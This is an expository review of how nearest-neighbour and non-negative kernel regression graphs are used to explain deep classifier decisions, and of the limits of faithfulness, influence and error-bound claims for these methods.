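# Explaining deep network decisions with graphs of the data: what they show and where they mislead

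## What a data graph is and what it is asked to explain

A data graph is a graph whose nodes are pieces of data, such as photographs or sentences, and whose edges join pieces that are similar by some measure. Researchers use such graphs to explain the outputs of deep neural networks. They place the input among the examples the network learned from and point to the ones nearby, rather than trace the millions of multiplications behind the output. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, date the idea of explaining by nearest neighbours to the 1990s.

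### From a classifier to a graph

A classifier assigns each input to one class out of a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a dataset behind many of the experiments in this field, holds 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, cats and dogs among them; 50,000 serve for training and 10,000 for testing. A deep classifier is a chain of functions, or layers,

$$f = f^{L}\circ f^{L-1}\circ\dots\circ f^{1},$$

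and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. Training adjusts the parameters of the layers until the outputs for the training photographs come close to their labels. The last layer gives one number per class, and a final rescaling turns these into class probabilities, which are never negative and add up to one.

Stopping the chain early, at layer $\ell$, gives an embedding, the list of numbers $z = f^{\ell}\circ\dots\circ f^{1}(x)$ that the network computes there for an input $x$. Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2020), in *Representing Deep Neural Networks Latent Space Geometries with Graphs*, passed CIFAR-10 photographs through ResNet-18, a widely used image network. Each photograph was 3,072 numbers at the input, 32,768 at a middle layer and 512 at the layer before the last.

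Suppose such a network receives a test photograph and outputs "cat" with probability 0.9. An analyst wants to explain this output with a k-nearest-neighbour graph, which joins each input to the $k$ inputs most similar to it. To build the graph, the analyst has to choose a layer, a similarity measure and a value of $k$.

An example's neighbours depend heavily on the layer used to find them. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, searched for the neighbours of a photograph of a blue car at different layers of ResNet-18. Neighbours from the earliest layers mostly shared its blue and white colouring. Those from the middle layers shared the shape of the hood and the position of the headlights. In the deepest layers, some neighbours looked quite unlike the test car but still had wheels and the general form of a vehicle. When the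 neighbours voted on the class, the choice of layer also affected accuracy much more than the choice of $k$.

For similarity, a common measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$s(z_i,z_j)=\frac{z_i\cdot z_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores their length. Lassance and colleagues use it only where the embedding has no negative entries, so that it stays between 0 and 1. Elsewhere they use a function that decreases as the straight-line distance grows. They warn that both measures work less well in spaces with very many dimensions, and that the same similarity value can mean different things at different layers.

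Now let $k$ be 5. The five training photographs most similar to the test photograph have cosines of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85. The first four are labeled "cat" and the last is labeled "dog".

The neighbour relation runs one way. A cat photograph can be among the test photograph's five nearest and yet have five closer neighbours of its own. *Inter-layer Information Similarity Assessment of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) therefore uses directed edges, which keep the count at exactly $k$ per node. Lassance and colleagues instead draw an undirected edge whenever either input is among the other's $k$ nearest, and a photograph in a crowded area can then end up with many more than $k$ edges. The adjacency matrix $A$ records the result:

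$$A_{ij}=\begin{cases}s(z_i,z_j) & \text{if } i \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest of } j,\text{ or } j \text{ among those of } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The degree matrix $D$ has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, where it holds the total edge weight at each node:

$$D_{ii}=\sum_j A_{ij}.$$

If no other photograph counts the test photograph among its five nearest, the row for the test photograph has five non-zero entries and its degree is 4.50. An optional last step replaces $A$ by $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, which divides each edge weight by the square root of the product of the two degrees. If the closest cat has a degree of 8, its edge to the test photograph shrinks from 0.95 to 0.95/6, or about 0.16, because that cat has strong ties to many other photographs. Graph construction has no single standard, and *Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in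 Latent Geometry Graphs* (2020) treats even making the edges undirected as optional.

The neighbours also give a prediction by weighted vote. The vote for "cat" is 0.80 if each of the five has a weight of 1/5, and 3.65/4.50, or 0.81, if the weights are proportional to the cosines. These weights are an example attribution, a measure of how much each training example contributes to one prediction. Non-negative kernel regression (NNK) chooses the neighbours and their weights together by reconstructing the input as a weighted sum of its neighbours, with no negative weights.

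The dog among the neighbours may mean that the network places the test photograph close to the border between cats and dogs, but it may also result from the number of neighbours counted. Lassance and colleagues illustrate their method with 20 CIFAR-10 photographs, five from each of four classes, and set $k$ to 5. Each photograph has only four others in its class, so at least one of its five neighbours must come from another class, which is why they chose that number. The full training set has 5,000 cats, so this constraint doesn't apply, but a reader who sees one neighbour from another class should still check how many photographs from the same class were available.

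An explanation can also go beyond one node's neighbours and use a region, which is a connected group of nodes that the analyst presents as the context for a decision. Reeb networks, for example, link small clusters of inputs with similar predictions. The better-known heatmaps colour the pixels of the test photograph by their importance to the output, and may mark the ears. Examples and regions instead show which other photographs the network treats similarly, and leave the viewer to work out what they have in common.

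The network itself doesn't need to take graphs as input for any of this. In the cat example, the classifier receives only pixels, and the analyst builds the graph afterwards. Graph neural networks do take graphs as input, and *Graph signal processing for machine learning* (Dong, Thanou and colleagues, 2020) reviews them alongside work that builds nearest-neighbour graphs from the layers of ordinary networks.

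### Three meanings of "because of these images"

Someone looking at the four cats and the dog may conclude that the output is "cat" because of these images. That can mean that the network places the test photograph near them (proximity), that a rule using only these images gives the same output (surrogate agreement), or that the output would be different if the network had been trained without them (training influence).

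Proximity is the easiest to establish, since it only requires reading off the cosines. It is also a weak finding, because every input has five nearest neighbours, even a photograph of something the network was never trained on. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that it is hard to say how similar two cases must be for one to explain the other, and that a user who cannot see why they count as similar is unlikely to accept the explanation.

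Surrogate agreement compares the vote's output with the network's. In the example both give "cat", although the vote puts it at 0.80 and the network at 0.90. One match is weak evidence, so researchers count matches over many inputs. Yadav and Chaudhuri did this for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, using only the nearest training photograph to each. Its label matched the network's output in 32.8% of cases when they measured nearness at the first layer, and in 88.1% at the last.

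Training influence is about a network that nobody has trained yet. Write $T$ for the training set, $S$ for the five neighbours, and $p_T$ for the probabilities from a network trained on $T$. The influence of the five on this output is then

$$p_{T}(\text{cat}\mid x)-p_{T\setminus S}(\text{cat}\mid x).$$

The direct way to find it is to leave the example out and train again, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes for single examples. Retraining takes a lot of computation, so many methods estimate the effect instead. Influence functions, the best known of these, use the gradients of the loss, which describe how a small change in the parameters would change the network's error.

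The literature often uses one name for all three. *What is Training Data Attribution?*, from the documentation of the software library quanda, lists estimates of retraining, interpretable surrogate models and searches for similar training samples as ways to reveal the data points "responsible for the model's decisions". That description is too strong for the last two. By contrast, *Improving classifier decision boundaries using nearest neighbors* (2023), which lets neighbours determine part of the output, states that its approach does not yield influence.

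The cat example shows how one of the three can hold without another. The border between "cat" and "dog" may run between the test photograph and the four cats, in which case the network outputs "dog" while the vote still gives "cat", so there is proximity without surrogate agreement. Even at the last layer, the nearest photograph in Yadav and Chaudhuri's test had a different label from the network's output about 12% of the time. Surrogate agreement can also occur without proximity, because any five training photographs of which four are cats will reproduce the output "cat" on this one input, wherever they lie in the embedding. Agreement over thousands of inputs is harder to get by luck, but it is still only a match between outputs, and a rule that searches for neighbours by raw pixels could achieve it on an easy dataset.

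Even together, proximity and surrogate agreement do not show that a training image influenced a prediction. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the label of the nearest training image at the last layer matched the prediction of Yadav and Chaudhuri's network in 99.8% of cases. Yet when they removed up to 20 nearest neighbours of a test digit and retrained the network, the predicted label changed for at most 1% of the digits. They suggest that the remaining images hold enough information for the network to learn the same thing. The same could easily happen with the cat, because removing four CIFAR-10 cats would leave 4,996 others.

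A training example can also influence a prediction without being close to the input, because an unusual example can shift the parameters in ways that affect distant inputs. *RelatIF* (2020) describes a network that guesses the language of a surname. For the Russian name Vasyukov, the five training names with the highest influence scores were all labelled "Japanese", including Tokovoi and Bakai. They are poor neighbours for Vasyukov, and a vote among them would give "Japanese". The paper's method corrects for examples that have a large effect on everything, and it returned names such as Gasyukov and Tsayukov. When the paper compared this method with nearest neighbours on images, it found substantial overlap but "a fundamentally different set of points". Nobody checked these influence estimates by retraining, so the example shows how influence and proximity can differ, but not how often they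 do.

Gradients and internal representations still rank training data differently in newer and larger models. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve ways of scoring training documents on seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Rankings from gradients agreed only weakly with rankings from the models' internal states, and their correlation with rankings from separate text-embedding models was negligible. These models generated text rather than classifying inputs. Gradient scores are also approximations, so low correlation alone does not show which ranking is wrong. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) compared scores with the results of actual training on random subsets of the data, and earlier representation-based methods did poorly.

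### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the network does. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction about reoffending with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that a test of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of the explanation, since someone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

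Neighbour explanations are very prone to this confusion because photographs are so easy to interpret. Dong, Boström and colleagues looked at the ten nearest neighbours of a cat and noticed that most had white fur around the mouth or chest and all had triangular ears. They took the ears to be important to the classification. They may be right, but the neighbours would share this feature whether or not the network used it, since nearly all cats have triangular ears.

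Surrogate agreement is a partial test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg call it fidelity and trace it to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The MNIST result gives a reason to doubt this strong assumption, since a very simple rule can match a network's labels almost perfectly on easy data. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness rather than expect it to be perfect.

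The trouble is that the measures conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three published criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency asks how far the output falls when only the part of the input that the explanation picks out remains; a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness asks how far it falls when that part disappears; a large fall is good. Infidelity asks how badly the importance scores predict the change in output when the input changes. An invented case shows how the first two can clash. Suppose that the network gives these probabilities when parts of the cat photograph are hidden:

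| Parts left visible | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|
| Ears, fur and eyes | 0.9 |
| Ears only | 0.5 |
| Fur only | 0.3 |
| Ears and eyes | 0.6 |
| Fur and eyes | 0.8 |

One explanation picks out the ears and another picks out the fur. Keeping only the ears lowers the model's score by 0.4 and keeping only the fur lowers it by 0.6, so the ears rank higher on sufficiency. Removing the ears lowers the score by 0.1 and removing the fur lowers it by 0.3, so the fur ranks higher on comprehensiveness. Both calculations are correct, but the rankings differ because the fur contributes more in combination with the eyes than it does alone, and the two criteria weight this differently.

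Shanklin and colleagues restrict their proof to explanations that score or select parts of an input, so it does not cover weights on training examples, but a similar split appears there too. Surrogate agreement resembles sufficiency because it measures whether the chosen examples are enough to reproduce the output. Training influence resembles comprehensiveness because it measures what happens without them. The MNIST neighbours did very well on surrogate agreement and very badly on training influence.

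*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Shanklin and colleagues propose choosing the criterion according to the explanation's purpose, an approach that also applies well to the cat and its neighbours. An engineer who hopes to correct an output by deleting five bad photographs needs evidence of training influence. If the aim is a simple stand-in for the network that an auditor can check by eye, the relevant measure is surrogate agreement. Someone who only wants to browse similar cases needs only proximity.

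## Choosing and weighting neighbours by non-negative kernel regression

The plain vote on the cat photograph came to about 0.8 because four of its five nearest neighbours were cats. The vote depends only on how similar each neighbour is to the test photograph, so it would be the same whether the neighbours showed four different cats or were nearly identical shots of one cat, which the network would place at almost the same point. If they were shots of one cat, the vote would count the same evidence four times, and a larger $k$ might only add more of them.

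NNK avoids this by comparing the candidates with one another as well as with the input. Shekkizhar and Ortega (2019), in *Neighborhood and Graph Constructions using Non-Negative Kernel Regression*, use the $k$ nearest neighbours only as candidates for reconstructing the input. If a candidate lies in nearly the same direction from the input as a closer one, it adds almost nothing to the reconstruction and gets a weight of zero. They liken the ordinary nearest-neighbour rule to thresholding in signal processing, which keeps the components that correlate most strongly with a signal. Thresholding is ideal only when the components are at right angles, which is rarely true of the embeddings of similar photographs.

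*DeepNNK* (Shekkizhar and Ortega, 2020) applies the method to trained classifiers. It takes embeddings from the second-to-last layer and uses NNK to make the prediction from training images. The network is still trained with its original last layer, which NNK replaces only for evaluation.

### Reconstructing an input from its neighbours

NNK measures similarity with a kernel, a function $K$ that equals the inner product of transformed versions of two inputs, $K_{ij}=\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)$. *DeepNNK* mostly uses the cosine similarity $s(z_i,z_j)$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

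$$K_{ij}=\frac{1+s(z_i,z_j)}{2}.$$

For this kernel, the transformation $\phi$ divides the embedding by its length, puts a 1 in front of it and divides the whole list by $\sqrt{2}$, so every transformed input has length 1. Other kernels can have a $\phi$ with infinitely many entries, but the method never has to compute it because it uses only the similarities.

Let $S$ be the set of $k$ candidates for input $i$. NNK chooses the weights $\theta_j$ that solve

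$$\min_{\theta\ge 0}\ \Big\lVert \phi(x_i)-\sum_{j\in S}\theta_j\,\phi(x_j)\Big\rVert^2 .$$

Multiplying out the square gives

$$1-2\sum_{j\in S}\theta_j K_{ij}+\sum_{j\in S}\sum_{k\in S}\theta_j\theta_k K_{jk}.$$

The single sum reduces the error when the weighted neighbours are similar to the input, and the double sum increases it when they are similar to each other. An ordinary vote has no equivalent of the double sum. Without the rule against negative weights, the best reconstruction might subtract one photograph from another, and a neighbour that counts against its own label is hard to interpret.

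Solving this problem usually leaves many of the $\theta_j$ at exactly zero. The remaining weights need not add up to one, so *DeepNNK* rescales them before the vote:

$$w_j=\frac{\theta_j}{\sum_{l\in S}\theta_l},\qquad \hat\eta(x_i)=\sum_{j\in S}w_j\,y_j .$$

Here $y_j$ is the label of neighbour $j$, written as a list with a 1 for its class and a 0 for every other class. The weights $w_j$ are NNK's example attribution. An analyst still has to choose $k$, but it now sets the number of candidates, and the data determine how many of them appear in the explanation.

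### When two neighbours both keep a weight

Suppose that input $i$ has two candidates, $a$ and $b$, with $K_{ia}=0.9$, $K_{ib}=0.8$ and $K_{ab}=0.7$. Setting the derivatives of the objective to zero gives two equations:

$$\theta_a+0.7\,\theta_b=0.9,\qquad 0.7\,\theta_a+\theta_b=0.8 .$$

Their solution is

$$\theta_a=\frac{0.9-0.7\times 0.8}{1-0.7^2}=\frac{0.34}{0.51}=\frac{2}{3},\qquad \theta_b=\frac{0.8-0.7\times 0.9}{1-0.7^2}=\frac{0.17}{0.51}=\frac{1}{3}.$$

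These already add up to one. A vote in proportion to similarity would have split the weight much more evenly, 0.53 to 0.47.

If $a$ and $b$ are closer together, with $K_{ab}=0.95$, but their similarities to the input are unchanged, the same formulas give 1.44 for $a$ and $-0.56$ for $b$. Since NNK forbids negative weights, $b$ gets zero. The best weight for $a$ alone is 0.9, which becomes 1 after rescaling. Candidate $b$ drops out only because $a$ now covers its direction.

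The general condition comes from the numerators of the two fractions. For candidates $j$ and $k$ both to keep a weight, $K_{ij}-K_{jk}K_{ik}$ and $K_{ik}-K_{jk}K_{ij}$ must both be positive, which is the same as

$$K_{jk}<\frac{K_{ij}}{K_{ik}}<\frac{1}{K_{jk}}.$$

In the example, the ratio in the middle is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. With $K_{ab}=0.7$, the permitted range is 0.7 to 1.43, which contains the ratio, so both neighbours stay. With $K_{ab}=0.95$, the range narrows to 0.95 to 1.05, which excludes the ratio, so $b$ is dropped.

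The *DeepNNK* preprint mistakenly gives the upper limit as $1/K_{ik}$. The limit is $1/K_{jk}$ in the theorem that Shekkizhar and Ortega proved in 2019, and in the recent restatement in *GraphNNK* (Bolević, Brajović and colleagues, 2026). The misprinted limit could never exclude $k$, because $K_{ij}/K_{ik}<1/K_{ik}$ whenever $K_{ij}$ is below 1. It would keep $b$ at $K_{ab}=0.95$, contrary to the direct calculation.

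For the cat photograph, the five cosines become kernel values of 0.975, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94 for the cats and 0.925 for the dog. Suppose that any two of the cats have a cosine of 0.97 with each other and that each has a cosine of 0.80 with the dog. NNK then gives the nearest cat a weight of 0.75, the dog 0.25 and the other three cats zero. The vote for "cat" falls only from 0.81 to 0.75, but the explanation now consists of two photographs instead of five, and the dog has more weight in it.

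Dropping the redundant cats makes the vote more vulnerable to wrong labels, because NNK removes much of the repeated evidence that could outvote them. If someone had mislabelled the nearest cat as a dog, an equal vote among the five neighbours would still favour "cat" by three to two, but NNK would give "cat" no weight.

With three or more candidates, checking them in pairs is no longer enough. Shekkizhar and Ortega describe the geometry for the Gaussian kernel, $K_{ij}=\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. Each neighbour that NNK keeps defines a flat boundary through itself, at right angles to the line from the input, and NNK excludes anything beyond that boundary. Together the boundaries enclose the input in a polytope, a region with flat faces. The 2019 paper also shows, in a corollary, that every excluded point fails the pairwise condition against at least one neighbour that stays.

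A small example contradicts that corollary. The input is at the origin, $\sigma^2=5$, and the three candidates are $a=(1,1)$, $b=(1,-1)$ and $c=(1.5,0)$. Their similarities to the input are 0.82, 0.82 and 0.80. Candidate $c$ passes the condition against $a$ and against $b$, but the full optimisation gives $a$ and $b$ weights of 0.49 each and $c$ zero, because $a$ and $b$ together make $c$ redundant even though neither does alone. The pairwise condition is therefore a guide to how NNK behaves, but finding the actual neighbours requires solving the full optimisation.

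### Exact duplicates

The formulas for $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ divide by $1-K_{ab}^2$, which is zero when the two candidates are identical. Suppose that $a$ and $a'$ are copies of one photograph, each with a similarity of 0.9 to the input. The objective becomes

$$1-1.8\,(\theta_a+\theta_{a'})+(\theta_a+\theta_{a'})^2 ,$$

so only the sum of the two weights affects the error. The minimum is at a sum of 0.9. Weights of 0.9 and 0, 0.45 and 0.45, or 0.2 and 0.7 all reach it, and nothing in the method favours one of these over another. What a user sees then depends on details of the software, such as the order in which it reads the images.

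The proofs in both papers leave this case out. The 2019 theorem concerns distinct points, and *DeepNNK* requires the kernel matrix of the chosen neighbours to have full rank, which is impossible if they include duplicates. Yet Shekkizhar and Ortega remarked on duplicates in CIFAR-10 when they displayed two of its test photographs with their NNK neighbours. Different photographs can cause the same problem if their embeddings point in the same direction.

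If two neighbours with identical embeddings are both labelled "cat", the vote is unaffected and only the division of weight between them is arbitrary. If one is labelled "cat" and the other "dog", the vote can take any value from 0 to 1. The pair's total weight is still well defined, so an analyst can merge identical embeddings before solving and report one weight for the group.

Near-duplicates have a single solution, but a small change in similarity can shift the weights sharply. If two candidates have a similarity of 0.99 to each other and each has a similarity of 0.90 to the input, they share the weight equally. If one candidate's similarity to the input falls to 0.89, it gets no weight. A photograph can therefore get zero weight because it resembles another that is slightly nearer the input, so a zero weight is not evidence that the network ignored the photograph in training.

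### What the DeepNNK error bound covers

Shekkizhar and Ortega also give a theorem on the accuracy of NNK predictions. Take two classes, with $y=1$ for a cat and $y=0$ for a dog. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability that a photograph like $x$ has the label "cat", and let $\hat\eta(x)$ be the NNK estimate. For a given training set $D$, the theorem is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\eta(x)-\eta(x))^2\mid D\big]\ \le\ &\mathbb{E}[\mu(\mathbb{R}^d\setminus C)]+A^2\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^{2\alpha}]\\&+\frac{2A'}{\mathbb{E}[\hat k]+1}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^{\alpha'}]+\frac{2}{\mathbb{E}[\hat k]+1}\,\mathbb{E}[(Y-\eta(x))^2].\end{aligned}$$

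Here $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs, and $C$ is the convex hull of the training data in kernel space, which is the set of all weighted averages of the transformed training inputs. $\hat k$ is the number of neighbours with a positive weight, and $\delta$ is the largest diameter of any polytope that such neighbours form. The constants $A$ and $\alpha$ limit how quickly the true probability can change with distance, and $A'$ and $\alpha'$ do the same for the variance of the labels.

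The result adapts a theorem from *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018). Their method divides the input space into simplices (triangles or their equivalents in higher dimensions) with training points at the corners, then interpolates the labels linearly inside each simplex.

The term $\mathbb{E}[\mu(\mathbb{R}^d\setminus C)]$ is the expected share of inputs that fall outside the hull. NNK has to extrapolate there, so the proof uses the maximum possible squared error, 1. Belkin and colleagues have a factor of 1/4 in the same place because their rule outputs 1/2 outside the hull, which is within 1/2 of any probability, so the squared error is at most 1/4.

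Taken literally, this term makes the *DeepNNK* bound uninformative. All transformed inputs have length 1, so they lie on a sphere, and any average of different points on it falls inside. A new photograph is therefore outside the hull unless its transformed version coincides exactly with that of a training photograph. For continuous data the term equals 1, which is already the most a squared difference between two probabilities can be. Defining the hull in the embedding, much as Belkin and colleagues define it on the inputs, would avoid this, but the proof would need reworking. The other terms are still a useful guide to what makes interpolation accurate.

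The term $A^2\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^{2\alpha}]$ accounts for the polytope's size. If the neighbours lie close together in an area where the true probability hardly changes, averaging their labels introduces little error. Since $\delta$ is a maximum over the whole dataset, one sparse area can make this term large for every input. The diameter also has to be measured with the input included. In the example with $K_{ab}=0.95$, only $a$ remains, and a single point has a diameter of zero even though it lies 0.45 away from the input in kernel space.

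The two terms with $\hat k$ in the denominator come from label noise. The last one contains the average noise, and the one before it allows for noise that varies across the polytope. If one label in ten is wrong at random, the variance is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$, and with five neighbours the last term is $2/6\times0.09$, or 0.03. More neighbours reduce this term because independent errors partly cancel in an average.

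The factor $2/(\hat k+1)$ requires stronger assumptions than the theorem lists. Belkin and colleagues assume that inputs are spread uniformly over a convex region. An input is then equally likely to be anywhere in its simplex, which determines the distribution of the weights and gives a factor of $2/(d+2)$ for a simplex with $d+1$ corners. The *DeepNNK* proof assumes that NNK weights have the same distribution, but they come from an optimisation that does not guarantee it. The proof also replaces the average of $2/(\hat k+1)$ with its value at the average $\hat k$, which is smaller whenever $\hat k$ varies. If half the inputs have one neighbour and half have nine, the true average is 0.6, while the formula gives 0.33.

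A more basic difficulty is that the proof treats label errors as independent of the neighbour weights. That is reasonable if the kernel was chosen without using the labels, but a deep network learns its embedding from those same labels. If the network memorises a photograph of a cat labelled "dog", it may place the photograph among the dogs, and the label error then affects which inputs have it as a neighbour.

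Even a repaired bound would not cover the network's own decisions, because the theorem compares $\hat\eta$ with the true probability $\eta$ and does not involve the network's last layer. If two networks are identical except that the "cat" and "dog" outputs are swapped in one of them, they give opposite answers to every cat and dog photograph. Their embeddings are still the same, so NNK returns the same neighbours, vote and bound for both.

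High accuracy limits how often the interpolator and the network can disagree. Whenever they choose different classes, at least one of them is wrong, so the share of inputs on which they differ can't exceed the sum of their error rates. This limit is weak on the difficult inputs for which people most want explanations. NNK can also be more accurate than the network, in which case the two must disagree on some inputs. Bolević and colleagues replaced the last layer of a graph neural network with NNK, which at one point in training raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 82.7%. The two must have given different answers on at least 4.8% of the inputs, where the NNK neighbours explain a prediction that the network did not make.

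### Leaving an example out without training again

The leave-one-out error measures how well NNK predicts each training label from the other training examples:

$$R_{\text{loo}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\hat\eta_{D\setminus i}(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the error on one example and $D\setminus i$ is the training set without example $i$. The example has to be left out because otherwise each photograph would be its own nearest neighbour and the error would be close to zero.

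Shekkizhar and Ortega relate this quantity to $R_{\text{gen}}$, the error on new data. They take a 1979 theorem by Devroye and Wagner on nearest-neighbour rules and replace the fixed $k$ with the average number of NNK neighbours:

$$P\big(|R_{\text{loo}}-R_{\text{gen}}|>\epsilon\big)\le 2e^{-N\epsilon^2/18}+6e^{-N\epsilon^3/(108\,\mathbb{E}[\hat k](2+\gamma))}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the maximum number of points that can share one nearest neighbour. It is 2 on a line and increases with the embedding dimension. The paper acknowledges that $\gamma$ makes the bound hard to compute.

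The bound is also very loose at realistic dataset sizes. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with an average of ten neighbours, a tolerance $\epsilon$ of 0.05 and a $\gamma$ of only 2, the second exponential term is 5.99, which places no restriction on a probability. Bringing the term below 1 would take over 60 million images, and far more with a realistic $\gamma$. The theorem still supports the general idea that leave-one-out error approaches the true error as data accumulate, provided that the examples are independent and the similarity measure is fixed.

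A trained embedding breaks that condition. *Channel-Wise Early Stopping without a Validation Set via NNK Polytope Interpolation* (Bonet, Ortega and colleagues, 2021) gives the procedure as an algorithm. It trains the network on all $N$ examples for a number of steps and computes their embeddings. For each example, it then finds NNK neighbours among the other $N-1$, predicts the label from them and records the error. The example is left out of its own prediction, but the network that computed the embeddings was trained on it.

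Let $h_D$ be an embedding trained on the full set $D$, and $h_{D\setminus i}$ one trained without example $i$. The procedure takes neighbours from $D\setminus i$ but uses $h_D$, whereas a full leave-one-out test would use $h_{D\setminus i}$ with the same candidates. The full test would take 50,000 rounds of training on CIFAR-10. Shekkizhar and Ortega avoid it for that reason and because random differences between training runs would obscure the effect of one example. They state that their version involves no retraining.

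Leave-one-out error can be much lower than the error on new photographs. Suppose that a network memorises random labels in ten classes and moves each class to its own tight cluster. Every training photograph then has neighbours with the same label, so the leave-one-out error is zero, but the error on new photographs with random labels would be 90%. A low leave-one-out error shows that the training labels are consistent with the embedding. It cannot show what the network would have predicted had it been trained without that example, so it does not measure training influence either.

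Real networks are less extreme, and the estimate carries some information. Shekkizhar and Ortega trained three versions of a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, one without the usual safeguards against overfitting. In that version the leave-one-out error stayed above the training error, and they propose this gap as a warning sign of overfitting. However, Bonet and colleagues report that the estimate is less accurate than one from an ordinary validation set of labelled examples kept out of training. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of measuring similarity in high-dimensional embeddings.

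To address this, Bonet and colleagues compute a separate estimate for each channel, the part of a layer's output that comes from one filter. They tested this on small networks that distinguished planes from ships in CIFAR-10. In networks trained without safeguards against overfitting, the leave-one-out error of most channels was lowest at about the same point in training as the loss on test images. They then used the estimate to decide when to stop training. Over ten random starts, this led to higher test accuracy than using a validation set. However, the validation method had to set aside 20% of the labelled images, so some of the advantage may come from the extra training data.

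## Whether the graph predicts what the network predicts

The error bound for NNK leaves out the network's last layer, so researchers have to measure whether neighbours give the same outputs as the network. They usually freeze a trained network, remove its last layer and use training examples to classify each test input from its embedding. They then compare the results with those of the intact network. Most published comparisons use accuracy alone, although two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree about many inputs.

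### Replacing the last layer with a vote

Shekkizhar and Ortega ran this test on CIFAR-10 in 2020 with the three versions of their seven-layer network. The regularised version had 32 channels in each convolutional layer and two safeguards against overfitting: random mirroring of the training photographs, and dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step. The under-parameterised version had the same safeguards but only 16 channels per layer. The overfit version had 32 channels per layer and neither safeguard.

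In all three versions, NNK was about as accurate as the network's own last layer, and its error fell slightly as $k$ grew. A vote weighted by similarity got worse as $k$ grew, because a larger $k$ brings in photographs from farther away, which belong to other classes more often. The weighted vote counts all of them, while NNK gives most of them a weight of zero. A linear classifier that Shekkizhar and Ortega fitted to the same embeddings also did poorly, so not every replacement for the last layer works as well as NNK.

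They repeated the comparison on Wide-ResNet-28-10, a much stronger network. NNK reached 97.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which they describe as similar to the original network's. They did not report how often NNK gave the same answer as either network.

Shekkizhar and Ortega also proposed using NNK to choose between networks. They take a leave-one-out error above the training error as a sign of overfitting. They take a lower one as a sign of underfitting, because the embedding already separates the classes better than the last layer does. They argue that the two errors should be close in a good network, but the errors could also be close in a network that has memorised random labels.

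A second measure describes how much the vote changes from one photograph to its neighbours. For a training photograph $x_i$ with $\hat k$ NNK neighbours, the spread is

$$\nabla(x_i)=\frac{1}{\hat k}\sum_{j=1}^{\hat k}\big[\hat\eta_{D\setminus i}(x_i)-\hat\eta_{D\setminus j}(x_j)\big]^2 .$$

A value near zero means that nearby photographs get similar votes. After 20 passes through the training data, the regularised network had slightly more values near zero than the other two versions. The three versions also differed only slightly in test error, so this was a weak test of whether the spread can rank networks.

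Bonet and colleagues tested NNK's use for model selection more directly in their early-stopping experiments, though only on networks with five channels per layer. Stopping based on the leave-one-out error of the whole layer produced the most accurate networks, but took many more passes through the data than the channel-by-channel version. The channel-by-channel version kept its advantage over a validation set with only 1,000 labelled photographs. Computing the estimate once every ten passes brought the running time close to that of the validation method.

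These results concern performance on new photographs, not agreement with the network. Bonet and colleagues also found that when they left only one channel of the second-to-last layer active, the network's last layer classified the photographs badly, while NNK did much better using the same channel. NNK can therefore find class information that the last layer does not use in the same way, so an accurate vote is evidence about the embedding and only indirectly about the network's decisions.

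More recent tests give mixed results. Dong and colleagues' method, EBE-DNN, takes an equal vote among neighbours at each of ResNet-18's 20 convolutional layers. On CIFAR-10, the vote at layers 16 and 19 was about as accurate as the network, but at layer 15 its accuracy dropped sharply and many of the neighbours came from other classes. An analyst therefore can't assume that a deeper layer will match the network better, or that two adjacent layers will behave alike.

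Dong and colleagues recommend ten neighbours for CIFAR-10, so each prediction uses 0.02% of the training photographs. That makes the explanation short enough to inspect, but the analyst chooses the number of neighbours, $k$, so the small number is not evidence that the network itself depends on so few examples.

On MNIST, the vote was more accurate than the network at nearly every layer. As with NNK on the graph neural network, some of the neighbours must therefore explain answers that the network did not give.

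The match also depends on the type of network. *Improving classifier decision boundaries using nearest neighbors* tests predictions made from only the three nearest training images. It averages the network's outputs for those images rather than their labels, which should make agreement easier. On CIFAR-10, predictions from the neighbours were 85.3% accurate with ResNet-10, against 85.2% for the network itself. With VGG13, they were 79.9% accurate, against 81.6% for the network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the neighbours were slightly more accurate than ResNet-10 (58.6% against 57.7%) but much less accurate than VGG13 (44.8% against 50.5%).

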